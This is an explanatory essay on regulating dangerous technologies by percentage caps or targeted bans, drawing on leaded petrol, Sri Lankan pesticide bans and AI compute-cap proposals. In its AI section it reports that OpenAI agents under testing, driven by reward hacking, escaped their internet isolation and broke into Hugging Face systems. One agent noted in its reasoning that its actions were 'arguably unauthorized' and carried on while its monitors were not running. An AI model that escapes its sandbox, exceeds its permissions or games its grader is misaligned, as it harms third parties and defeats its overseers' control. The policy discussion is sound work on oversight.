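# Percentage Caps or Outright Bans: How to Regulate Dangerous Technology Practices

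## What a percentage cap does and what a ban on a practice does

When some uses of a technology are dangerous, governments more often limit the technology than abolish it, and they have two broad ways of doing so. A percentage cap limits a total, such as the tonnes of a chemical sold, to a stated share of an earlier year's figure or of some larger whole, and the people under the cap choose which uses to cut. A targeted ban prohibits one named practice, whatever the total amount of activity. Regulators have faced this choice with pesticides, lead in petrol, sulphur dioxide, farm antibiotics and ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 2026 legislators and companies began to face it with artificial intelligence.

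During a drought, a water company can tell every household to use 20% less water than last year and let each family choose between shorter showers and a brown lawn, which is a percentage cap. Or it can ban hosepipes without restricting showers, which is a targeted ban. The ban saves the water the hosepipes were using, minus whatever people then pour from watering cans. Regulators call it substitution when one practice replaces another, and the new practice may be safer or more dangerous than the old one.

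Chemicals law uses the word "ban" more broadly. In *Government Risk Management Approaches Used for Chemicals Management* (2022), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, reserves it for a prohibition on all activity with a substance and calls a prohibition on particular activities a restriction. A targeted ban is closer to a restriction in this sense. The European Union's rule on arsenic compounds, for example, is a restriction because it prohibits using them to preserve wood, to keep weed and barnacles off boat hulls or to treat industrial water, but allows other uses.

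### Hazard and risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, defines a hazard in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) as a thing's inherent potential for harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will hurt someone or damage something people value. Risk also depends on how much people use the thing. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, in *Hazard and Risk*, gives the example of a dangerous area behind a physical barrier, where the hazard remains but the risk almost disappears. Analysts often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the loss it would cause, a formula that HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard* gives for public health students. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can therefore have the same score.

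Sometimes the hazard is so severe that exposure hardly matters. The HSA always classes exposure to airborne asbestos as high risk, because a single exposure may cause a fatal lung disease, while it classes a short spell at a display screen as very low risk. *Risk Reduction Tools for Chemicals Control*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), likewise advises governments to act on hazard alone against chemicals that cause cancer or damage genes, since officials cannot assume that every user will handle them safely. Elsewhere, UNEP lets exposure guide the decision and accepts the volume that a country makes or imports as a proxy for it. A cap on volume depends on that proxy, which becomes less accurate as more of the harm comes from fewer tonnes.

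Regulators have options besides caps and bans. HSE gives the example of a business that keeps a flammable substance on its premises. The business could stop storing the substance, use less of it, or switch to a safer one. If it has to store the substance, it could store it more safely. That last option matters for AI, where some people would allow a dangerous activity to continue if its operators can show that they have made it safe enough.

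### The choices inside a cap

A regulator writing a cap must first decide what to count. The simplest measure is the number of uses, or their weight or volume. If some uses seem much worse than others, the regulator can instead use a risk-weighted indicator, which multiplies each use by a score for how dangerous it is and adds up the results. Much of the cap's effect then depends on how those scores are set.

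The baseline, the year or amount from which the cut is measured, can matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a household normally uses 300 litres of water a day but used 400 last summer, when it filled a swimming pool. A 20% cut from last summer's use would leave it 320 litres, more than it normally uses, while a 20% cut from its normal use would leave 240. Households that had already saved water before the baseline year do worst, because they have the least left to cut.

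A cap can also limit an activity to a share of a growing total. Suppose the water company lets each household put a quarter of its water on the garden. A household that uses 300 litres a day can put 75 on the garden. If its use grows to 400 litres, it can put 100 on the garden without breaking the rule. It could even get more garden water by leaving the kitchen tap running. A fixed limit of 75 litres avoids both problems, though it becomes more restrictive each year for a household whose use grows for good reasons. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy for it, distinguishes percentage limits on AI from absolute ones, and lists both separately from taxes and "hard lines", its phrase for flat requirements. The difference matters for AI because companies keep adding computing power, and a company that doubles its total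 can do twice as much of the limited activity under a percentage cap.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology has 100 uses, of which 95 are ordinary, with a hazard of 1 each, and five are dangerous, with a hazard of 100 each. If every use is equally likely to go wrong, adding up the hazards gives a fair measure of risk. The total is 95 × 1 + 5 × 100 = 595, and the five dangerous uses account for 500 of it.

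| Rule | What users end | Risk left | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of uses | 50 ordinary uses | 545 | 8% |
| Halve the number of uses | 5 dangerous and 45 ordinary uses | 50 | 92% |
| Ban the dangerous practice | 5 dangerous uses | 95 | 84% |
| Halve the risk-weighted total, with correct scores | 3 dangerous uses | 295 | 50% |
| Halve the risk-weighted total, with the dangerous uses scored at 10 | 73 ordinary uses | 522 | 12% |

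The top two rows describe the same rule. A cap that halves the number of uses can lower risk by anywhere from 8% to 92%, depending on which uses people give up. People tend to give up the uses worth least to them, so if the dangerous uses are also the profitable ones, the reduction will be close to 8%. A cap on the unweighted number of uses would have to cut that number by more than 95% before it forced even one dangerous use to end.

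Weighting fixes this if the scores are right. Halving the total score of 595 means cutting it to 297.5. Ending all 95 ordinary uses would leave 500, and ending two dangerous uses as well would still leave 300. Users must therefore end at least three of the five dangerous uses, and ending those three alone is enough because it leaves 295.

Now suppose the regulator scores each dangerous use at 10 instead of 100. The official total becomes 95 + 50 = 145 and the target 72.5, which users can reach by ending 73 ordinary uses and keeping all five dangerous ones. The official risk would halve, but the real risk would fall by only 12%. Someone who instead ended all five dangerous uses would remove 84% of the real risk but get credit for a fall of only 34% and miss the target. A weighted cap can still have some effect on the dangerous practice when the scores are imperfect. In this example, it forces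 users to end at least one dangerous use if each is scored above 19. At 19 or below, they can meet the target without ending any.

The ban does well in this example partly because we assume that the regulator knows which five uses are dangerous and can describe them in a rule, and that the people who ran them stop. If all five moved instead to some permitted practice with a hazard of 60, risk would fall to 395, a cut of about a third. If the regulator did not know which uses were dangerous, it could not write a specific ban.

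### The same choice in AI

The question became urgent for AI in the summer of 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got past the controls isolating them from the internet and, without any human direction, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued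 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, study or run AI models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project measure it in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the specialised chips on which AI runs, and they convert chips of different power to a common unit.

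Training gives a model its abilities by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, until its output improves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a model can score well without doing what its makers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI recalls an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary driver of the July attack, in which agents went looking outside for the answers to their test. In one training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, such probing had become more frequent, and training had then reinforced it.

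Capabilities research is work, including experiments and training runs, that aims to make models more capable, as opposed to safety work or serving customers. The boundary is hard to draw, and Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition. They count any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the same work also improves safety. In their hypothetical example of what a company might disclose, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

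Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model in its own work, before or without public release. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale don't cover it, and they would not have covered the model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible for the attack, which was still being tested and which the company never meant to release. A government could restrict internal deployment without ending it. A deployment lag would let companies use only models above a set age for AI research (the AI Futures Project suggests nine months), and a freeze would bar them from using any model above a fixed capability level for that work.

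Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, and it comes in degrees. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry. In its full form, models develop their successors with little or no human involvement. The podcast host Rob Wiblin cites evidence in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that this might begin to be possible by the summer of 2027, after which progress could be two to twenty times as fast as now. That date is early by some estimates. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for a lesser milestone, the full automation of software engineering. The degrees matter in drafting a law because a ban on every use of AI in AI research would stop work that companies do daily, while a ban on the full form would forbid something that no company is known to have done.

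Chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. People and programs can read it, so it is one of the few ways to catch a model planning something it should not do. During the July attack, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Nobody saw this at the time because OpenAI had not run its monitors on those tests. The company estimates that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the system already knowing about the attack.

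Pacing means deliberately delaying when companies develop AI of a given capability. People disagree about how much the term covers. Amodei says it does not mean halting training, but the AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as its first option. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that opponents therefore attack things its supporters do not want.

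By the end of November the disagreement had reached legislators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* contrasts Amodei's outline of a law with a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei's law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors, while the bill would outlaw "superintelligent" AI. California's governor had meanwhile recommended powers to cap the compute that companies devote to AIs doing AI research.

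Supporters of a percentage cap think the danger lies in the overall speed of progress, so they want the law to limit the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities research. Supporters of a targeted ban think a few practices, above all AI that builds its own successors, carry most of the danger, so they want the law to prohibit those practices however much compute goes to capabilities research overall. Supporters of limits that depend on evidence would let a company proceed only when it has made a safety case, which is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

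## The case for percentage caps

Economists worked out the case for capping a total mostly while thinking about pollution, decades before anyone proposed slowing AI down. They wanted regulators to be able to cut an industry's harm by a set amount without learning how to run the industry. People who want to cap compute make much the same case, but they would limit GPU-hours instead of tonnes of pollution.

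### Letting companies choose what to cut

Suppose a modern factory and an old one each release 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the regulator wants to halve the combined total. Cleaning up costs the modern factory $10 a tonne and the old one $50. If the regulator orders each factory to cut 50 tonnes, the modern one pays $500 and the old one $2,500. If the regulator instead gives each factory permits for 50 tonnes and lets them trade, the old factory will buy permits at any price below $50 and the modern one will sell at any price above $10. Suppose they agree on $30. The modern factory cuts all 100 tonnes for $1,000 and sells its permits for $1,500. The old factory goes on releasing 100 tonnes and pays $1,500 for the permits, $1,000 less than it would have paid to clean up. Pollution still halves, but the total cost of cleaning up falls from $3,000 to $1,000.

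The regulator in this story never learned either factory's costs. To get the same result by direct order, the regulator would have had to find them out, and the old factory would have had good reason to exaggerate. John Dales, an economist in Canada, set out the idea of a market in pollution rights in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). A cap without trading captures part of the gain, since a company that chooses its own cuts will start with the cheapest, but the company cannot pay another to cut in its place.

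A regulator can also lower a limit on the total on a set schedule. It can announce limits of 100 tonnes for this year, 80 for next year and 60 for the year after, and companies can plan their investments around those figures. If the evidence changes, officials can change a number and leave the rest of the rule alone.

Another argument for caps is that people disagree about what the main AI danger is and what would protect against it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero lists a takeover by AI systems, a gradual loss of human influence and a concentration of power as possible dangers. A rule written for one danger would start with a dispute over what counts as safe enough, and he thinks a general slowdown could be better. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on compute applies equally to every leading company, so a government cannot easily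 use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but investigators would find that easier to prove than a biased judgement about safety.

The savings in the factory example depend on the assumption that a tonne of pollution does the same harm wherever it comes from. If the old factory is next to a school, the trade saves $2,000 by continuing to expose children to its pollution.

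### When a fixed quantity beats a price

A tax could produce the same savings. If the regulator charged $30 for every tonne, the modern factory would clean up completely and the old one would pay. A regulator who knew everyone's costs could get the same result with either a tax or a cap. Martin Weitzman, an American economist, asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which does less harm when the regulator has misjudged the costs. A tax fixes what companies pay per tonne but leaves the size of the cut uncertain, while a cap fixes the size of the cut but leaves its cost uncertain.

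Weitzman's answer depends on whether harm or cost grows faster. The harm done by each extra tonne may grow as pollution rises, and the cost of removing each extra tonne may grow as the cuts get deeper. If harm grows faster, missing the right amount is the more serious mistake, so the regulator should fix the amount. If cost grows faster, holding companies to an exact amount that turns out to be wrong is more expensive, so the regulator should set a price.

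For example, suppose a regulator wants companies to cut pollution by 50 tonnes because it believes the 50th tonne would cost $100 to remove and do $100 of harm if left. Each further tonne costs $1 more to remove than the one before, while each tonne short of the target does $4 more harm than the last. Cleaning up then turns out to cost $20 a tonne more than the regulator thought, so the best target would have been 46 tonnes. Under the cap, companies cut 50 tonnes, which is four too many and wastes $40. Under a tax of $100 a tonne, they stop at 30 tonnes, because the next would cost more to remove than the tax. That is 16 tonnes too few, and the loss is $640.

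If we swap the slopes, each further tonne costs $4 more to remove than the last, and the harm per tonne changes by only $1 with each tonne removed. The right cut is still 46 tonnes and the cap still wastes $40, but companies paying the tax now stop at 45 tonnes, which wastes $2.50.

Weitzman's formula gives the same result. When harm and cost both rise in straight lines, the average advantage of a tax over a cap is σ²(c − b)/2c², where b is the rise in harm per tonne, c is the rise in cost per tonne, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs. In the case where the cap did well, b is 4, c is 1 and σ² is 400 (an error of $20 in either direction). The formula gives −600, which is the difference between the cap's loss of $40 and the tax's loss of $640. Errors about the harm do not appear in the formula because companies respond to their own costs. As long as those errors are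 unrelated to the errors about cost, they affect the tax and the cap equally.

Economists have often used this result against caps. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Richard Newell and William Pizer, 2003) found that a price generally works better than a quantity limit for greenhouse gases, because carbon dioxide builds up over decades and one year's emissions barely change the harm done by the next tonne.

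Calero applies the same test to AI and gets different answers for different dangers. He thinks a hard cap suits catastrophic risks because the catastrophe either happens or does not. These risks include misalignment, where a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. He prefers a tax for job losses because these should grow more smoothly as companies use more AI. He also accepts that a cap has a drawback a tax avoids. A cap set too low could devastate the industry, and one set too high has no effect until companies reach it.

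Nobody has measured how steeply the marginal harm from AI progress, or the marginal cost of limiting it, rises. Weitzman's case for a cap therefore depends on the belief that harm rises abruptly beyond some level or speed of progress. By his reasoning, someone who expects harm to rise gradually should prefer a tax, even if they are just as worried about AI.

### Lead in petrol

The best precedent is the American phase-down of lead in petrol. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. By the early 1970s they were adding about 200,000 tons a year, and cars emitted it as fine particles. Lead damages children's brains, and total use was a good guide to exposure. Joseph Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37% over those years,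 closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. A gram of lead did roughly the same harm whichever refinery had added it, so this was a good case for letting refiners trade the right to use it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first limited the average amount of lead across all the petrol a refinery made, including unleaded. Refineries could therefore put more lead in each leaded gallon as they sold more unleaded petrol. Unleaded sales were growing anyway, because most new cars from 1975 onwards had catalytic converters, which lead ruins. With a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon, a refinery that sold half its petrol unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon, and one that sold three quarters unleaded could put in 2 grams. In 1982 the EPA began to count only the leaded gallons in the average.

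| From | Limit on lead |
|---|---|
| October 1980 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over all petrol (large refineries) |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per leaded gallon |
| January 1996 | Ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles |

Small refineries, which had looser limits before, came under the 1.1-gram limit in July 1983. The reduction from 1.1 grams to 0.1 was a 91% cut and took just over three years.

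The EPA let refineries trade lead rights under the 1982 limit. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed earned rights for the difference and could sell them to a refinery that used more. In 1985 the agency also let refiners bank their rights, or save them for use through the end of 1987. If a refinery made 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline in early 1985 with 0.6 grams of lead per gallon instead of the 1.1 allowed, it would have saved 5 million grams. It could have used them in 1986, when the limit was 0.1 grams, to make 12.5 million gallons at 0.5 grams. Banking gave refiners a reason to cut early and gave those with old equipment time to replace it.

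Robert Stavins, an economist at Harvard, reports in *Experience with Market-Based Environmental Policy Instruments* (2001) that refiners traded heavily. He cites an EPA estimate that the programme would cost about 20% less than alternatives without banking, saving about $250 million a year. The EPA made that estimate in 1985, so it is a forecast, not a measurement of actual savings. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (2003), Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell studied when actual refineries installed equipment that raises octane without lead. Low-cost refineries were more likely to install it, relative to high-cost ones, under the trading rules than under limits that bound each plant separately, as the factory example predicts.

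Some traders sold lead rights they had never earned, and the EPA was slow to catch them. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticised the agency for weak checking of refiners' reports and slow action on violations. The rule also led hundreds of small firms to start blending alcohol into leaded petrol, which nobody had planned for. This created more leaded gallons, each carrying an allowance of lead, so the blenders earned rights that they could sell to refiners. Like the household that left its kitchen tap running, they increased the total to get a larger allowance.

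In 1990 Congress passed a law banning leaded petrol for road vehicles from January 1996. By 1995 leaded petrol made up only about 0.6% of sales, so the ban's main effect was to stop anyone from going back to it. Aircraft, racing cars and some farm and marine engines could still use it.

The phase-down of leaded petrol supports the case for compute caps in several ways. Officials cut the use of lead by nine tenths in a few years while letting the industry choose how to comply, and the limit made the final ban easy. But the EPA already knew which substance did the harm and could measure it at a few hundred refineries, and catalytic converters were also reducing demand for leaded petrol. The cap was also much narrower than a cap on all capabilities research, since it limited lead but let refiners sell as much petrol as they liked.

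### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Larsen and Dean published the most detailed percentage-cap proposal for AI in November 2026. Under it, each company would regularly publish how it uses its compute and shift compute away from capabilities research.

To keep these accounts, a company would log every job on its chips. The entry for a research job would include its code and data, who ran it, which chips it used and how long it ran. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify that agent. The log would also include each customer request, which model answered it and whether the company later trained on the exchange. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

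Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the result every two weeks. Each report would give the shares, the method, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancy that an outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The auditor would verify the figures, though how well anyone could do that is a serious question. Larsen and Dean want the disclosures to go first into the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires of leading developers, and then into financial reports or some other channel where a false figure brings real liability. They expect this to affect the company internally too, since its chief executive and board will want to be sure that they are not lying.

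With those accounts in place, a company or a regulator could move the shares. Larsen and Dean give this example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capabilities research would go to serving customers, so the companies would have more to sell, which should make the cut much less painful than switching the chips off. The misuse checks and the other research would each nearly triple. Companies also train on some of their conversations with customers, so Larsen and Dean count that traffic as a contribution to capabilities. With it included, the cut would lower the capabilities total from 66% to 20%.

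They put four kinds of work at the centre of capabilities research:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data;
- generating or filtering training data;
- training more capable models;
- running models inside the company in support of any of these.

For borderline work, they rely on a practical test. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot use compute outside the capped category to greatly improve capabilities. They also put mixed projects under the cap. This is strict on safety researchers, whose work often has some use in improving models and who would have to compete for space under the cap with the teams training the next model. But a looser rule would let a company relabel its capabilities work as safety, which is probably the greater danger when so much money depends on the label.

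The AI Futures Project had proposed a different answer to the labelling problem in August. It would have required companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Auditors would check that a company had published the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, instead of judging whether the work was really about safety. A company that used its safety share for capabilities research would pay for the computing and then share the benefits with its competitors. The drawback is that researchers might avoid testing a company's most advanced methods, because they would have to publish them. The group suggested starting with a safety minimum of 5%, low enough that regulators could tolerate the loss if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

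Larsen and Dean argue for regulating inputs on the grounds that a policy can slow AI development only by reducing what goes into it (compute for training and experiments, and the labour of people and AIs) or by making companies use those inputs less efficiently. For example, requiring models to reason in words people can read, even if some unreadable form would be faster, would reduce efficiency. Compute is the easiest input to count because it runs on physical chips from a small number of suppliers, while good ideas can't be tracked this way. In their view, even enforcing rules unrelated to compute requires an account of a company's compute, because the company could otherwise obey a safety rule on most of its chips and ignore it on some that it hides.

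They suggest a limit of 15% from January 2027, which by their rough estimate would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They say a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. The proposal is best read as a first design for how a cap would work, and others can change the 15% figure.

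### Other ways to write the limit

Calero would combine three limits. Each company would have a hard annual cap on its research and development compute. Below the cap, it would pay a tax that rises as its use approaches the limit, though small companies would be exempt from the tax. No single training run could exceed a set size. He puts the main limit on research as a whole because the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research compute, and most improvements in algorithms come from the rest. The one-tenth figure comes largely from one estimate for one company in one year, so it may not hold generally.

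The cap on single runs is a backstop that keeps a company from putting its whole yearly allowance into one enormous model. A company might also hide research by calling it customer service, which Calero thinks would be harder with a huge training run than with thousands of small experiments. The tax addresses the steadier harms. As algorithms improve, companies will be willing to pay more for research compute, so under the tax they will gradually use more of it, whereas under a cap alone they would all run up against the same fixed limit. Calero would also raise the cap for a company with an approved safety case, which gives the company a commercial reason to spend money on safety.

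Calero rejects trading, the feature economists liked most about the lead programme. He thinks tradable permits fit AI poorly because a unit of computing at a leading laboratory is not interchangeable with the same unit at a start-up. Permits would go to whoever valued them most, probably the company closest to the most dangerous models. In the factory example, that company corresponds to the factory next to the school. An AI cap without trading keeps some of the advantages economists saw, since each company still chooses its own cuts and the regulator can still tighten the total, but it loses the savings from moving cuts between companies.

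The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that officials specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to less risky uses, such as serving customers or building applications. This places no burden on companies if the danger never appears, but someone must first identify the dangerous activities, which a general cap doesn't require.

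Amodei has considered a cap, but in the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, he instead favoured blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He left the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposed no values for them. Supporters of a cap can reply that a legislature could vote on a 15% cap now.

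### Why a share loosens as the total grows

Larsen and Dean's cap is a share of whatever compute a company has at the time. Another proposal fixes the limit at 10% of what a company was spending on compute at the end of 2026, however large the company becomes. The two limits are similar in the first year but soon diverge.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute at the end of 2026 and its total doubles every year.

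| Capabilities research at the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (64% of the total) | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Share cap of 19% | 19 | 38 | 76 | 152 |
| Fixed cap at 19 units | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Fixed cap at 10 units | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Cutting the share from 64% to 19% divides capabilities research by about 3.4. A total that doubles every year grows by that factor in about 1.75 years, so the company's capabilities research would return to its pre-cap level by the autumn of 2028 and exceed it by the end of that year. A 15% cap would keep research below its old level for about 2.1 years. If the total doubled every six months, the 19% cap would do so for only about ten and a half months.

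The share cap would still have an effect after that, because the company would always do 70% less research than it would have done without a limit. It would reach each level of research 1.75 years late, but the delay would never grow. The gap between the fixed cap and no limit, by contrast, widens every year, and by the end of 2029 the uncapped company would be using 27 times as much as the company held to 19 units.

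Fast growth is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Others still used most of the supply, so the leading companies had plenty of room to rent or buy more. A share cap might speed up growth, because compute moved to customers brings in revenue that pays for more compute, a fifth of which can then go to capabilities research.

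A company could also pad its total. If idle chips count, as they do in Larsen and Dean's example, a company could add old chips, leave them switched off and gain a little more room for research. Doing this with new chips would be expensive, and converting all chips to a common unit reduces the gain from old ones. But alcohol blenders found a cheaper version of the trick in the 1980s, and the simplest defence is to leave idle chips out of the total.

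A fixed cap would also be hard to maintain. After three years of doubling, 19 units would be about 2% of the company's compute, and officials would face enormous pressure to relax the limit. Calero suggests caps that rise over time at a rate the regulator can adjust. A limit that began at 19 units and rose by a quarter each year would reach about 37 after three years, far below the 152 that the share cap allows. The regulator would then decide how fast research grows, instead of letting it grow with the companies' compute purchases.

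The cap's unit matters too, because a fixed limit on spending loosens as chips improve and the same money buys more computing. If the price of a unit of compute fell by 30% a year, a cap of 10% of end-2026 spending would allow almost three times as much compute after three years. Calero recommends counting the calculations themselves, including those in failed runs, because companies could more easily manipulate a limit on spending or chip-hours.

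ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a large cut would set American companies back less than some people fear, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. That makes a cap easier to justify, but it also means that a modest cut may not slow progress very much.

### Do baselines reward past excess?

A percentage cut is hardest on those who had already cut back, such as households that saved water early, so critics object that it rewards past excess. Suppose two AI companies each have 100 units of compute. One spends 64 of them on capabilities research, and the other, which has put more into safety, spends 40. If a law makes each company cut its capabilities research by 70%, the first can still spend about 19 units on it, but the more careful company can spend only 12.

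This is a good objection to cuts measured from each company's own past use of the dangerous thing. It applies much less to the compute proposals, because they measure capabilities research against total compute. Under a 19% share cap, both companies in the example can use 19 units, and under a limit of 10% of their end-2026 compute, both can use 10. The careful company is much closer to compliance and has less to reorganise. The EPA's limits worked similarly. Every large refinery faced the same limit in grams per gallon, so those that had used the most lead had to remove the most.

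Under a percentage cap, a company with twice the compute gets twice the allowance. If the law sets a future date as the baseline, companies will hurry to buy chips before it. Legislators can reduce that problem by choosing a past date or averaging over several years. They could also give every company the same fixed allowance, but Calero warns that a company-level cap binds only the leaders and lets the others catch up, which is worse for some kinds of risk. An equal allowance would also reward a company for splitting in two, so the law would have to count related companies as one.

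## The case for banning the most dangerous practices

Percentage caps suit a substance like lead, where every gram does about the same harm. Supporters of bans start from cases where the harm varies. They argue that a few practices often do most of the harm, that people can agree on "none" more easily than on an amount, that a ban can be cheaper to enforce than a limit, and that some harms are unacceptable in any amount. The evidence is strongest for the first argument, and most of that evidence comes from one country's pesticide laws.

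### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In *Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides* (2010), Andrew Dawson and colleagues followed 9,302 patients who came to hospitals in rural Sri Lanka after poisoning themselves with pesticides. The share who died ranged from none to more than 40%, depending on the product. Death rates could vary widely even among products with the same farm use, or among products in the same World Health Organization (WHO) hazard class. A farmer could therefore often swap a very deadly product for a much less deadly one.

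Sri Lanka had an urgent reason to make that swap. Its suicide rate rose eightfold between 1950 and 1995, to 47 per 100,000 people, one of the highest in the world. Most of these deaths were from poisoning, often with pesticides that farming families kept at home. The government responded by removing the most dangerous products from sale:

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Banned parathion and methyl parathion |
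| 1991 to 1994 | Gradually cut imports of monocrotophos and methamidophos |
| January 1995 | Banned both for routine use, completing the removal of WHO's most toxic class |
| 1998 | Banned endosulfan |
| 2008 to 2011 | Banned dimethoate, fenthion and paraquat in stages |

David Gunnell and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka*, found that the country's suicide rate had halved by 2005, with 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. Duleeka Knipe, Gunnell and Michael Eddleston (2017), in *Preventing Deaths from Pesticide Self-Poisoning*, found that the rate fell 70%, from 57 per 100,000 people aged eight and over in 1995 to 17 in 2015. They estimate that the pesticide bans saved about 93,000 lives, at a direct cost to the government of less than $50 per life. That estimate depends on how many people would have died without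 the bans, which can't be observed directly.

Suicide rates fall for many reasons, so Gunnell and colleagues compared the timing of the fall with other changes in the country. The fall did not follow trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce or the civil war. Nor did it follow total pesticide use, so a regulator who tracked only that total would have missed what was happening. Suicide fell among men and women of all ages.

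To test the effect of the later bans, Knipe and colleagues compared deaths after 2011 with the number predicted by the previous decade's trend in *Suicide Prevention through Means Restriction* (2017). Pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015, while suicides by all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, so few people seem to have turned to another method. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide, so having a less poisonous product in the house can prevent a death rather than just delay it.

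The bans did not work smoothly. In *Influence of Pesticide Regulation on Acute Poisoning Deaths in Sri Lanka* (2003), Darren Roberts and colleagues studied the records of one rural hospital. After the 1995 ban, farmers switched to endosulfan, and the hospital's deaths from it rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. The government then banned endosulfan too, and three years later the number had fallen to three. But the hospital's total pesticide deaths at the end of the decade were about the same as in 1991, because more people were poisoning themselves and the next group of products was still dangerous. At this hospital, a single ban would have looked like a failure. The national gains came because the government kept monitoring hospitals and banned the next product when it began to kill people.

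Farmers appear to have lost very little. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning Result in Reduced Agricultural Output?* (Manuweera et al., 2008) compared Sri Lankan yields with those of nearby countries. Yields varied from year to year, but the changes did not coincide with the 1995 and 1998 bans and were no larger than elsewhere. The cost of growing rice did not rise sharply either. The study used national figures, which could hide losses on particular farms, and it predates the bans of 2008 to 2011.

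All these studies of suicide share a weakness. Sri Lanka banned the products nationwide, so researchers could compare the country only with its own past. Hospital care may have improved over the same years. But better care would not explain why deaths from endosulfan rose and fell with its use, or why the fall in suicides after 2011 was almost entirely in pesticide deaths.

Evidence from other countries also supports bans. *Prevention of Suicide with Regulations Aimed at Restricting Access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides* (Gunnell et al., 2017) reviewed national bans on commonly used pesticides in six countries and found that pesticide suicides fell after the bans in every country except Greece. Other governments had restricted sales without banning products, but the review found no high-quality study of whether that worked. It therefore provides good evidence for bans but very little on how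 they compare with limits.

Sri Lanka also used a limit before its 1995 ban, cutting imports for several years. But like the American limits on lead, this one applied only to named pesticides that officials already knew were harmful.

Nobody has anything like those hospital records for AI. Supporters of a ban on self-improving AI believe it poses most of the danger, but self-improvement has not happened in its full form. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, which would have remained legal under a ban that covered only AI building its own successors.

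### Agreeing on none

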